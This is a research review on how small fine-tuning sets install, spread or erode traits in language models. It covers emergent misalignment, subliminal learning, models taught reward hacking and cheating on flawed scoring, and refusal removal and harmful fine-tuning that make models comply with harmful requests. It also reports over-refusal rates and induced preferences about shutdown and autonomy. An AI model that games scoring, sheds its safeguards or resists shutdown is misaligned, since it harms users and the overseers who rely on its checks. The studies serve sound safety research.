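Almost all the training sets that worked consist of questions and answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether this format matters. They found persona features in four open models, much as Wang and colleagues had in GPT-4o, then searched a million web documents for the passages that activated those features most. The passages contained villains, accounts of domination, and much sarcasm and mockery.

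The researchers built two kinds of training set from the documents for three of the features. For the first, GPT-4o mini tidied up the human-written text but kept its content and tone, and the researchers put a suitable question before it. For the second, GPT-4o mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

The human-written text did not reliably make models misaligned, with either 500 or 1,000 examples. The highest rate was 4.6% of answers, in Gemma 3 27B, which was also incoherent 32% of the time. Training the same model on 1,000 of the newly written pairs raised misalignment to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs made from one model's documents also increased misalignment in another model. Pairs made from random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3. The subject matter therefore contributed a good part of the effect, but only when it was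 presented in the newly written pairs.

Training on the raw documents made 21 of the 23 relevant features that the researchers examined more active, but it didn't produce coherent misbehaviour. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that a conversation does this more efficiently than a story. This would also explain why plain statements about Pangolin worked in the example from Marks and colleagues, since those statements describe what the Assistant does and a story about a villain does not. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from that of a language model's wording, because the successful pairs had both.

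Evidence about consistency of voice is more indirect. LIMA's thousand answers shared one tone, and shuffling the answers to the questionnaire statements harmed the model's abilities more than keeping them consistent did. Neither experiment varied only the voice of the answers. More training does not always improve a persona. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026), which trained models to lead users through Socratic questioning, got its best results with small adapters and short training.

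### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A training set can also pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. Willison (2025) describes the best-known example of this effect, which is called subliminal learning. Researchers gave GPT-4.1 a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 on the resulting lists, which contained only numbers, and the copy's answer when asked for its favourite animal changed from dolphin to owl. The effect seems to require that both models start from the same weights, so it depends on how a particular network encodes its outputs rather than on meaning hidden in the numbers.

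Very little data is not enough to change a model by training it on another model's number lists. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to speak German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. An ordinary copy trained on these lists for ten passes never replied in German. With 100,000 such lists, it did so at most 4% of the time. But when the researchers mixed the original 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained model replied in German to 72% of messages that mentioned Michael and to no others.

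It is odd that ordinary lists should strengthen the effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the 5,000 lists are ambiguous on their own, because the model can associate German either with continuing a list or with the name Michael. It tends to settle on the list, which never comes up in normal conversation. The other users' lists rule out that association and leave the name. Their simple model of this gives the share of the trait that appears in conversation as

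L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m)),

where n is the number of lists carrying the trait, m is the number of ordinary ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the two kinds of task match. The constants a and c represent the pull of the original model. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 lists alone give 0.03, and the full mixture gives 0.76.

Contrasting examples had the same effect in the experiment with archaic bird names. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, to the 600 archaic examples, 72% of Qwen's replies to Michael and 77% of Gemma's had a 19th-century persona. Adding unrelated instruction data did not help. The number of archaic examples also mattered, since Gemma's rate was only 7.7% with 100 of them in a training set of the same total size. In both experiments the trait depended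 on a name in the prompt, so it was much narrower than a new default personality.

### Size against breadth

The table lists the main experiments in order of how many examples targeted the trait. A dash marks a figure missing from the accounts cited above.

| Experiment | Examples | Passes or updates | Model | Trait and how far it spread | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | 66 statements | 120 updates | Qwen3-8B | Resistance to harmful requests; personality not measured | Inverted, shuffled and irrelevant statements |
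| OpenAI | 80 answers | – | GPT-3, several sizes | Chosen values, on the topics trained | Set of similar size and style |
| Betley, Cocola and colleagues | 90 biographical answers | – | GPT-4.1 | Persona of Hitler, on unrelated subjects | – |
| Ishikawa and colleagues | 90 questions with scored replies | Until a target score | Five small models | Expressing feelings; some change in flattery and truthfulness | Reversed reward, five runs each |
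| *TINY_SCHILLER* | 127 | 2 passes | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Manner of one character | None |
| *What am I, if not an AI?* | About 200 questions with scored replies | – | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Human identity; more direct political answers | Original models |
| Betley, Cocola and colleagues | 208 bird names | – | GPT-4.1 | 19th-century persona, beyond birds | – |
| Chua and colleagues | 600 answers | – | GPT-4.1 and two open models | Claims of consciousness; preferences about shutdown, privacy and autonomy | Claims to be non-conscious, a toaster or a human |
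| Clarke and colleagues | 600 archaic bird answers | – | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 4B | 19th-century persona in at most 10% of replies | Other users' names; added modern bird names |
| Vetter and colleagues | 1,000 question-and-answer pairs | 1 pass | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | Misalignment in up to about 11% of answers | Human-written text; random documents |
| *InterviewSim* | About 1,375 per person | 3 passes | Qwen3-8B | Manner of a real person, not their knowledge | 100 answers in a prompt |
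| Profanity experiment | About 2,000 | – | Llama 3.1 8B | Swearing; a few malicious answers | Copy trained on clean text |
| Clarke and colleagues | 5,000 number lists | 10 passes | Qwen3-8B | No German replies | Longer training; added ordinary lists |

The number of training examples does not determine how broadly a model changes. Training on 90 biographical answers affected GPT-4.1 across many subjects, while training on 600 answers about birds hardly changed two smaller models. Differences between the models probably explain part of this. OpenAI found that its 80 samples were more effective on larger versions of GPT-3, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models lost more of their alignment after training on bad medical advice (a correlation of 0.90 across 12 models).

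The strength of learning is another likely cause. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trait on the subject of their training with how often they showed it elsewhere. If p is the first rate and q the second, the results lay close to a line

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve. With the invented values α = −1.5 and β = 1, a model that shows the trait in half of its answers on the training subject shows it in about 7% of answers elsewhere. At 93% on the training subject, the figure elsewhere rises to 50%. Qwen and Llama models of different sizes shared much the same line. Longer training or a higher learning rate mostly moved a model along it.

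This suggests that training heavily on a few examples could spread a trait as widely as training lightly on many. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the training settings but not the number of examples, so this idea still needs to be tested. If it is correct, a model whose general character appears unchanged by a tiny training set may not have learned that set very well.

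## Whether induced traits hold in new settings and under later training

A trait that carries over to new subjects may still depend on the form of the conversation. Nearly all the training sets in the experiments above consist of chats, and researchers usually test the trained models in chats too. But models also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as search and email. A trait may fade in agent work or after further training.

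### Personas in emails

In an informal follow-up to Open Character Training, researchers gave the published character-trained models tasks that began with long instructions and a list of tools. In each task, the model called tools and read simulated results before sending an email. The researchers then ran the body of the email through the classifier that Maiya and colleagues had trained to recognise personas. They tested 10 of the 11 personas on all three small models, leaving out the misaligned persona because they could not access it.

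In ordinary chat, the classifier identified the personas about as well as in the original study, with F1 scores from 0.86 to 0.94 depending on the model. In the emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so the personas were still partly recognisable, though some carried over much better than others. Models trained with distillation but not introspection scored only 0.18 to 0.26, so introspection, the last stage of training, helped in the new format as well as in chat.

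Some of the fall may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat answers and may be worse at recognising a persona in an email. A model also has reason to drop its manner in this task, since an email goes out in the user's name and few users want an assistant's poetic style in their correspondence. One reader of the study proposed asking for emails in an ordinary chat, which would show whether the emails or the tools caused the loss. The researchers tested only the models' manner, not whether the personas changed which actions they took. Anthropic's chat-based safety training for Claude 4 carried over poorly to tool use, which suggests that dispositions can weaken in the same way.

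### Default and local personas

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that whether a trait spreads to new settings or stays where the model learned it depends on which persona the training changes. A model has a default persona, which it shows when nobody tells it how to behave, and local personas, which appear under particular system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's first message). On their theory, the default persona influences all the local ones, so a change to the default spreads to all of them, while a change to a local persona affects only that persona.

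In a small experiment, system prompts only partly overrode a model's default behavior. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without any system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they then added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26% of them. The original model, when told to accept everything, accepted only 76%.

For the main test, they trained 120 models. They took two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and taught them four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They taught each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, one prompt per model. (The goblins come from an incident at OpenAI, where a habit of creature metaphors rewarded under a "nerdy" persona spread to other personas.)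 If B is how strongly a model shows the behaviour, then

narrowness = B(under the training prompt) − average B(under other prompts),

which is large for a trait that stays local and near zero for one that spreads fully.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged the activations at the last input token, and compared the direction of that average with the direction of the average without a system prompt. The further a prompt moved the model, the narrower the trait the model later learned under it, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. A trait taught under "You are a helpful assistant", which barely changes the persona, spread widely. The correlations varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues caution that distance predicts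 which prompts will confine a trait more than others, but not how far the trait will spread.

They also changed the distance deliberately, which is better evidence than a correlation. In one test, they used a prompt that casts the model as a playful mentor. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under this prompt as it would by default, then taught it reward hacking under the same prompt. The narrowness of the hacking fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried.

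The theory matters in practice for anyone who fine-tunes a model more than once, because an earlier fine-tune, even on an unrelated subject, can affect how widely the next trait spreads. When models first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt and then learned flattery under other prompts, the flattery spread more widely than in models without the goblin training. Its narrowness was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 in the models without that training.

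Zhao and colleagues also managed to confine a trait largely to the system prompt used in training. While teaching Qwen to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, they penalised any change in the answers it gave with no system prompt. Goblins then appeared in 61% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under other prompts. Without the penalty, the figures were 56% and 39%.

Many small training sets for personality use no system prompt or a generic one, so on this theory the traits they teach should change the default persona and spread to other settings. A trait taught under an elaborate role-play prompt is more likely to appear only under similar prompts. The experiments used only fixed system prompts, so they do not show whether this holds when the context builds up over a conversation. They also measured each trait straight after training, so they do not show how long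 it would last.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that tuned models tend to move back towards what they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and divide it into two effects. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the further tuning has moved a model, the faster it returns when later training pushes the other way.

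Their mathematical argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so training on a dataset amounts to learning to compress it. A model of limited size cannot compress every dataset perfectly and does best overall by favouring the largest. When a small new dataset disturbs the balance, compression of all the earlier ones gets worse, but by far the most for the small ones. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end:

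F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ,

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that dataset and the model's predictions. The force F is the same along the whole chain, so the size of a dataset acts as the stiffness of its spring. Suppose that the pretraining text is a million times larger than the tuning set (an invented ratio). The same disturbance would then shift the model's fit to the tuning set a million times as far.

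In the theory, the large dataset can be either the pretraining data or the main body of post-training data. In the second case, the small dataset serves a secondary aim. A personality taught to an ordinary assistant with a few hundred examples would then be what later training most easily undoes.

The proof assumes a particular probability distribution over possible texts, which Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation. It also describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning uses them one after another and does not return to earlier ones.

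In one experiment, researchers tested a positive tone, which is close to a personality trait. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their scores dropped faster when the negative training began and ended up lower. The decline was steep at the start and then levelled off. A parallel experiment with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern. The early drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had been pretrained on more text.

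To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points during tuning. They trained a later copy to imitate an earlier one, and the earlier copy to imitate the later. Training loss was always lower when the later copy imitated the earlier one, although the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

The steeper drop after more positive training doesn't follow from the spring formula alone, since a larger tuning set should make a stiffer spring. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, attributes the drop to deeper tuning taking the model further from its stable state and so creating a stronger restoring force. If so, adding more examples of the same kind will not make a trait more durable. That would be some evidence against the view that stable character takes extended training, though its defenders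 could answer that thousands of film reviews are the kind of narrow data they distrust.

The later training in these experiments also directly opposed the trait. A model that becomes gloomy after training on 2,000 gloomy reviews may have learned this from the reviews alone, without any influence from its pretraining. Training on unrelated data is a better test of whether a trait fades by itself.

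### Compassion after ordinary post-training

Two studies tested this with concern for animals, a value that ordinary post-training seldom addresses. Both taught the value in mid-training, an extra stage of training on documents between pretraining and instruction tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents described organisations that got better results by considering animals' welfare, and linked this concern with being a helpful, honest and harmless AI, without stating that the model should care about animals.

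The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and asked it 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. A judge model scored the answers for compassionate reasoning. The model trained on documents scored 77%, while one trained on questions and compassionate answers with similar content scored 40%. But after both models were trained on 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals, the first model's advantage had disappeared.

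The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers, so the higher score is weak evidence that documents teach values better than conversations do. The loss is more informative because it shows that training on a few thousand ordinary examples can weaken a strong effect produced by millions of tokens.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 compassion documents, then trained copies on 5,000 examples of either general assistance, such as brainstorming and summarising, or computer programming. They trained other copies with reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts from one of these two categories. They scored the models on a later version of the same test.

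| Training after the compassion documents | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised, general assistance | 35.7% |
| Supervised, programming | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, general assistance | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, programming | 30.3% |

Supervised training on programming raised the score by five points, which is within the margin of error, while training on general assistance nearly halved it. One question came from a farmer considering culling the wild horses on his land. The model trained on general assistance recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head. The programming-trained model also described culling as perhaps the most effective method, but it discussed the ethical problems and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

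Seawell and colleagues suggest that general assistance and moral judgement use overlapping representations in the network, so training one disturbs the other, while programming uses largely separate ones. They did not measure these representations. Although all the later training was in English, the two models also differed on non-English questions, where the programming model scored 48.6% and the general-assistance model 22.9%.

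Differences in the quality of the training data could explain part of the gap. The general-assistance examples came from a dataset with known errors and careless answers, and the model trained on them scored 22% on the test's control questions, down from 56% before the training. It may have become worse at answering questions of any kind. The researchers also had no copy trained on programming without the compassion documents, so it is hard to say how much of the 65.2% comes from a lasting value and how much from the fuller answers of a model trained on better data.

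The reinforcement learning results are a reason not to conclude from Reflection AI's equation that a trait irrelevant to the reward will survive. Compassion has little to do with programming, yet the compassion score fell by half in the programming run. Compassion may have affected the reward after all, because a separate model scored the answers and may have preferred ones that kept to the point. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different scoring models, so the difference in their results may not be due to the subject alone.

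### Evidence that character can harden

Some training seems to make a model's character harder to change. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI chose 15 traits they considered beneficial, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They generated conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes to make their lights brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids the update or limits it to a few robots, with a way to undo it.

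The researchers then trained a model with reinforcement learning in which these conversations made up 5% of the data. They trained a baseline with the same amount of computing power on standard data only. Across 53 tests of safety and usefulness not used in training, the trait-trained model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher than the baseline. It did better on 44 of the tests and significantly worse on three.

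The reward mattered more than the conversations. Training on the same 5% of conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of the ten tests checked. The gains also extended to other subjects. A model whose special conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in programming tasks.

Part of the change was greater caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals do not explain all of the improvement.

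The first durability check added instructions telling the models to give bad medical guidance. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful medical adviser helped both models equally. So the trait-trained model still responded to instructions, but harmful ones affected it less.

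The more demanding test was harmful fine-tuning, in which they trained the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They measured how far each score fell:

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
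| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the trait-trained model's behavior worsened much less on other subjects. Narrow training can evidently change how a model behaves in one field without replacing its general character.

However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The researchers used the matched baseline elsewhere in the study but not here, and they acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench a model's behaviour. The result is therefore good evidence that something in the training made the model's character harder to change, but much weaker evidence that the beneficial traits did. It also does not show that small datasets have this effect, because 5% of a large training run at OpenAI may be far more data than most people could collect. Jagadeesh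 and colleagues suggest that a few steps of supervised training bring out a persona only shallowly, while training like theirs can entrench it. They warn that such training could entrench undesirable personas in the same way.

The earlier finding that most character-trained personas resist harmful fine-tuning comes from an informal study of the 11 personas from Open Character Training. The researchers trained each persona and an ordinary copy of the same model on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. After training on each dataset, they asked eight general questions 50 times each, which gave 1,200 answers per persona in total. A judge model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores of 30 or less as critical failures.

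In Qwen 2.5 7B, the ordinary model failed critically in 7.0% of answers. All 11 personas failed less often, including those unrelated to safety, with rates from 4.4% for humour to 6.0% for the persona trained to cause harm covertly. The smallest differences could be chance, since a gap of one percentage point could easily arise between two samples of 1,200 answers. The covert-harm persona's result is hard to explain if good character provides the protection, although covert harm is also the kind a judge model is most likely to miss.

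The results were more extreme in Llama 3.1 8B. After the harmful training, the ordinary model had an average alignment score of 85.0, compared with 91.2 for the sycophantic persona and 65.9 for the sarcastic one. The sarcastic persona had been mildly protective in Qwen, so a persona's effect depends on the model.

The researchers think character training teaches a model to judge what kind of situation it is in, which keeps it from applying a narrow set of bad examples to its whole identity. To test this, they wrote a constitution for that skill alone. The resulting model failed critically in 7.9% of answers, slightly more often than the ordinary model. A version that combined the skill with good character failed critically in 3.8%. Both figures are based on far fewer answers than those for the original personas.

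A simpler explanation is that any extra training makes a model slower to change. Ruling this out would require a control model given the same amount of training on varied, neutral text before the harmful examples. Readers pointed out that the study had no such control, and the researchers replied that they were planning one, along with a "neutral constitution" of statements like "I respond to questions when asked". Until those results exist, the experiment shows that character-trained models can be more resistant, but not that their character is the reason. The researchers also measured only misalignment, and did not test whether the humorous model was still funny after learning to give bad financial advice.

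### Training methods compared on the same data

The training method may affect a model's existing character as much as the training data does. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *Objective Matters*, using the same subjects, adapters and settings for each. They trained small instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks in maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using up to 800,000 tokens, about the size of LIMA's training set. They then measured whether the models had become more likely to endorse statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

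With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the choice of method made little difference to how easily users could trick the models into giving harmful answers. Differences in both safety and persona became clear with larger sets. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, three methods increased endorsement of the dark traits:

- supervised fine-tuning;
- direct preference optimisation;
- inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour so that the model associates it with being asked.

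Two other methods produced no statistically significant change at any size. One, called odds ratio preference optimisation, combines imitation of good answers with a penalty for resembling bad ones. The other adds a penalty for departing from the original model:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(π, π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two preference methods also used unsafe answers as examples to avoid, so the data were not perfectly equal. This cannot fully explain the difference, since direct preference optimisation had those examples and still shifted the persona. The more stable method, odds ratio preference optimisation, also learned less maths. With 800,000 tokens of maths training, it reached 60.0% on a maths test, while inoculation prompting reached 73.5%.

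Persona is measured by questionnaire, so the shifts may partly be changes in how the models describe themselves. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied the character the models already had, not a newly installed trait. Although none of these studies tested it, the penalty should also protect an installed trait if the reference model π₀ already has it, because the loss rises whenever the new model's answers depart from π₀'s.

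A more selective penalty can interfere less with useful learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed scoring system, the model learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of its answers, even when told not to. A general penalty on change prevented the cheating but also most of the improvement in programming. Penalising change only in the default persona cut the cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the improvement. This suggests a developer could preserve a model's general character while still teaching it new skills.

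### Which traits are likely to last

A trait taught with a small training set is most vulnerable to later training on examples of the opposite behaviour. A few hundred or a few thousand such examples were enough to undo a positive tone, a political leaning or, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a malicious character.

Training on unrelated material is less predictable. Supervised training on code seems to leave a model's values largely unchanged, while training on general assistant chat can weaken them. The same probably applies to manner, perhaps more strongly, since every ordinary chat answer is also an example of a different voice. A sarcastic model would therefore lose more of its sarcasm from training on 5,000 polite answers than on 5,000 pieces of code. This is an inference, because none of these studies gave a model a harmless manner with a few hundred examples and measured it again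 after ordinary training.

The best evidence that traits last comes from broad dispositions such as truthfulness and caution. OpenAI reinforced these in many kinds of situations, and they were consistent with the model's earlier training. They persisted even when the model learned to give harmful advice in one field. A small training set is unlikely to provide that much reinforcement, so a trait that depends on one is more likely to last if later training stays on a narrow subject or penalizes changes to the model's default answers.

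## What happens to personality when safety tuning is removed

Removing a model's refusals can be a much narrower change than training it on new material, but it can still alter the model's personality. Most researchers start with an ordinary assistant, remove its refusals and look for changes in its personality. A few give the model a character first and then remove the refusals, which tests more directly whether a trait lasts. Others add a trait to a model whose safety tuning is already weak or gone. No one seems to have run a controlled experiment that uses a small training set to give a model a trait, removes its refusals and then checks whether the trait remains, so any answer has to combine evidence from these partial tests.

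### Personality scores after three kinds of removal

*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three ways of removing safety tuning from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: refusal removal, harmful fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers. All six altered models scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for harmful compliance, so differences in their personalities can't be due to one method having worked much better than another.

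The researchers gave every model the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Harmful fine-tuning changed the scores most in both Qwen and Llama. Reinforcement learning and refusal removal had milder effects that varied by model. Reinforcement learning left Qwen's Big Five scores almost unchanged but changed its scores on the darker traits. In Llama, it changed the darker trait scores markedly, while refusal removal left the Big Five scores close to the original.

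Harmful fine-tuning also did severe damage to the models' abilities, as these test scores (in per cent) show:

| Test | Model | Original | Refusal removal | Reinforcement learning | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Qwen | 71.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 9.1 |
| School maths | Llama | 84.6 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 0.7 |
| Following instructions | Qwen | 68.9 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 24.9 |
| Following instructions | Llama | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
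| Truthfulness | Qwen | 62.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 55.0 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 41.4 |

A model this damaged may not be able to fill in a questionnaire sensibly. Random answers would move its average on every trait towards the middle of the scale. If the model used to describe itself as kind and honest, this would look like a sharp fall in agreeableness and a sharp rise in psychopathy, so the largest shift in the study is the least trustworthy evidence about personality.

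Harmful training is not always so destructive. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports training an "evil" character into models while preserving their general ability. Kabir and Tiganj also did not train a copy on harmless text for comparison. Costa and Vicente found that training even on correct medical advice made models less consistent in character, so some of the drift probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

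Another test in the same study is more informative about disposition. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models to judge whether harmful requests broke safety rules and deserved a refusal, rather than to answer them. The models altered by reinforcement learning judged the requests much as the originals did, although they would have complied with them. Harmful fine-tuning largely destroyed this judgement. After refusal removal, Llama kept nearly all of it and Qwen lost some.

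Models can keep one part of caution, the ability to recognise danger, after losing the habit of acting on it. This ability could still affect behaviour after reinforcement learning. When a prompt instructed the models to consider safety before answering, their harmfulness scores fell from almost 5 to 1.53 for Qwen and 2.56 for Llama. The same prompt hardly changed the scores after harmful fine-tuning.

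### Optimism and doubt in stock-market decisions

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) measured choices instead of questionnaire answers. It compared two larger models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, each with a publicly available copy that lacked refusals. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate about a company, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. Each model made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks with five repetitions, for a total of 21,600 across the four models.

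Short-term share prices are close to unpredictable, so a steady difference between two models that read the same reports reflects an inclination rather than skill. The original models never refused this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove and any difference was a side effect.

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals. The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Both versions of each model were tested on the same Polish market, so the market's rise over the period does not explain the gap. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

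On a scale from 0 to 1, average self-reported confidence was 0.109 higher in the edited Qwen and only 0.008 lower in the edited Gemma. However, the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%.

Each model also had to write a sentence giving the case against its own decision. In these sentences, the edit reduced words expressing risk or uncertainty from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen, while concessions such as "although" became more common. The decisions were as consistent as before, with repeated runs agreeing 91% to 95% of the time in all four models.

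The optimism result is the most reliable of these because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. A second prediction made in advance, about very low confidence ratings, failed because the models almost never gave them. Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run, so the result based on that list is exploratory.

Fafuła argues that the edit damaged an unrelated disposition rather than releasing opinions that safety tuning had held back, because releasing them should have made both models more confident. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since safety tuning may have restrained the two models differently. More seriously, the study has no control edit of similar size along an unrelated direction, so the optimism could come from losing the refusal direction in particular or from almost any disturbance of the weights. The results also cover only one role, one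 language and one supplier of edited models.

The study also shows how informal comparisons can mislead. In an earlier pilot, removing refusal seemed to eliminate doubt, but the two copies of the model had been compressed differently. With clean copies, the edited Gemma reported lower confidence. Later, an outdated formatting file that came with the edited Gemma garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard and repeat that run.

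Signs of reduced caution also appear in legal work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* reports that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence from its summaries, while the edited copy kept them. On general tests, the edit changed three ability scores by at most one point but lowered truthfulness by 7.1 points.

Removing a model's refusals therefore seems to leave its abilities and much of its character in place while making it less cautious. This fits the thin-layer view, which holds that caution is easier to remove than humour or terseness. But nobody had deliberately trained a personality trait into these models, so the results can't show whether one would have survived.

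### A hobbyist's bartender

A hobbyist project comes closest to the full sequence. Its maker fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 9,374 message pairs from one person's conversations. According to the model's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, the resulting character, Bella, talks like a laid-back bartender and likes to disagree. The maker then edited a copy to remove its refusals. According to the maker's page for that copy, which also appears on the model-hosting site FriendliAI, the original refused 98 of 100 test requests and the edited copy refused 6.

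The maker reports that the voice remained but became drier and terser. Both versions were given a prompt about finding a box labelled "things that almost happened", which they could open only once. The original described seeing blank walls and unlabelled boxes inside, then closing the box for good. The edited copy replied, "nah. you don't get it. that's a whole thing."

In a run of 200 surreal prompts, the original filled its context window (the text a model can consider at once) after about 72 exchanges. The edited copy fit at least 95, so its exchanges were roughly a quarter shorter. It was also warier at the start of conversations. The original sometimes confused itself with Bella Swan, the heroine of *Twilight*, but the edited copy no longer did.

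The maker says safety tuning had padded the model's answers and made its voice more cautious. That is plausible for this model but does not seem to hold generally, because the edited models in Fafuła's study wrote longer admissions than their originals, by 4.0 words in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen.

The evidence is weak. The maker was the only judge of the voice and knew which version had written each answer. The maker also didn't test an ordinary Llama with the same edit, which would have shown whether the edit makes any model this small terser. Finally, the edited copy had to be restarted partway through the run, and the maker noticed that its answers became punchier afterwards, so the length of the conversation was affecting the quality being compared.

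Some of Bella's manner may also come from the recommended system prompt rather than the weights, because the prompt names the character and forbids disclaimers and bullet points. Bella's training set was more than nine times the size of LIMA's, so it offers little evidence about small datasets. Bella is an encouraging anecdote about conversational style, but it offers no evidence about the model's choices.

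### A character learned from the start of pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a much stricter test with far more data. Researchers trained models of up to three billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens. They added short first-person comments to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the total, in which an assistant character judged the preceding text against a written constitution. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some never. All the models then received the same post-training.

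Before safety tuning was removed, the models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining followed the constitution best. In moral dilemmas involving an AI, they chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Models trained on the same comments only near the end of pretraining showed no such improvement.

The researchers then deleted the refusal direction. All the models became easy to misuse, and those trained on the comments lost the most resistance. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas also fell, but the models that had learned the character from the start still scored higher than the others. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples had a similar effect. Direct harmful requests had succeeded about 2% of the time and now succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, while the models that had learned the character from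 the start still scored best on values.

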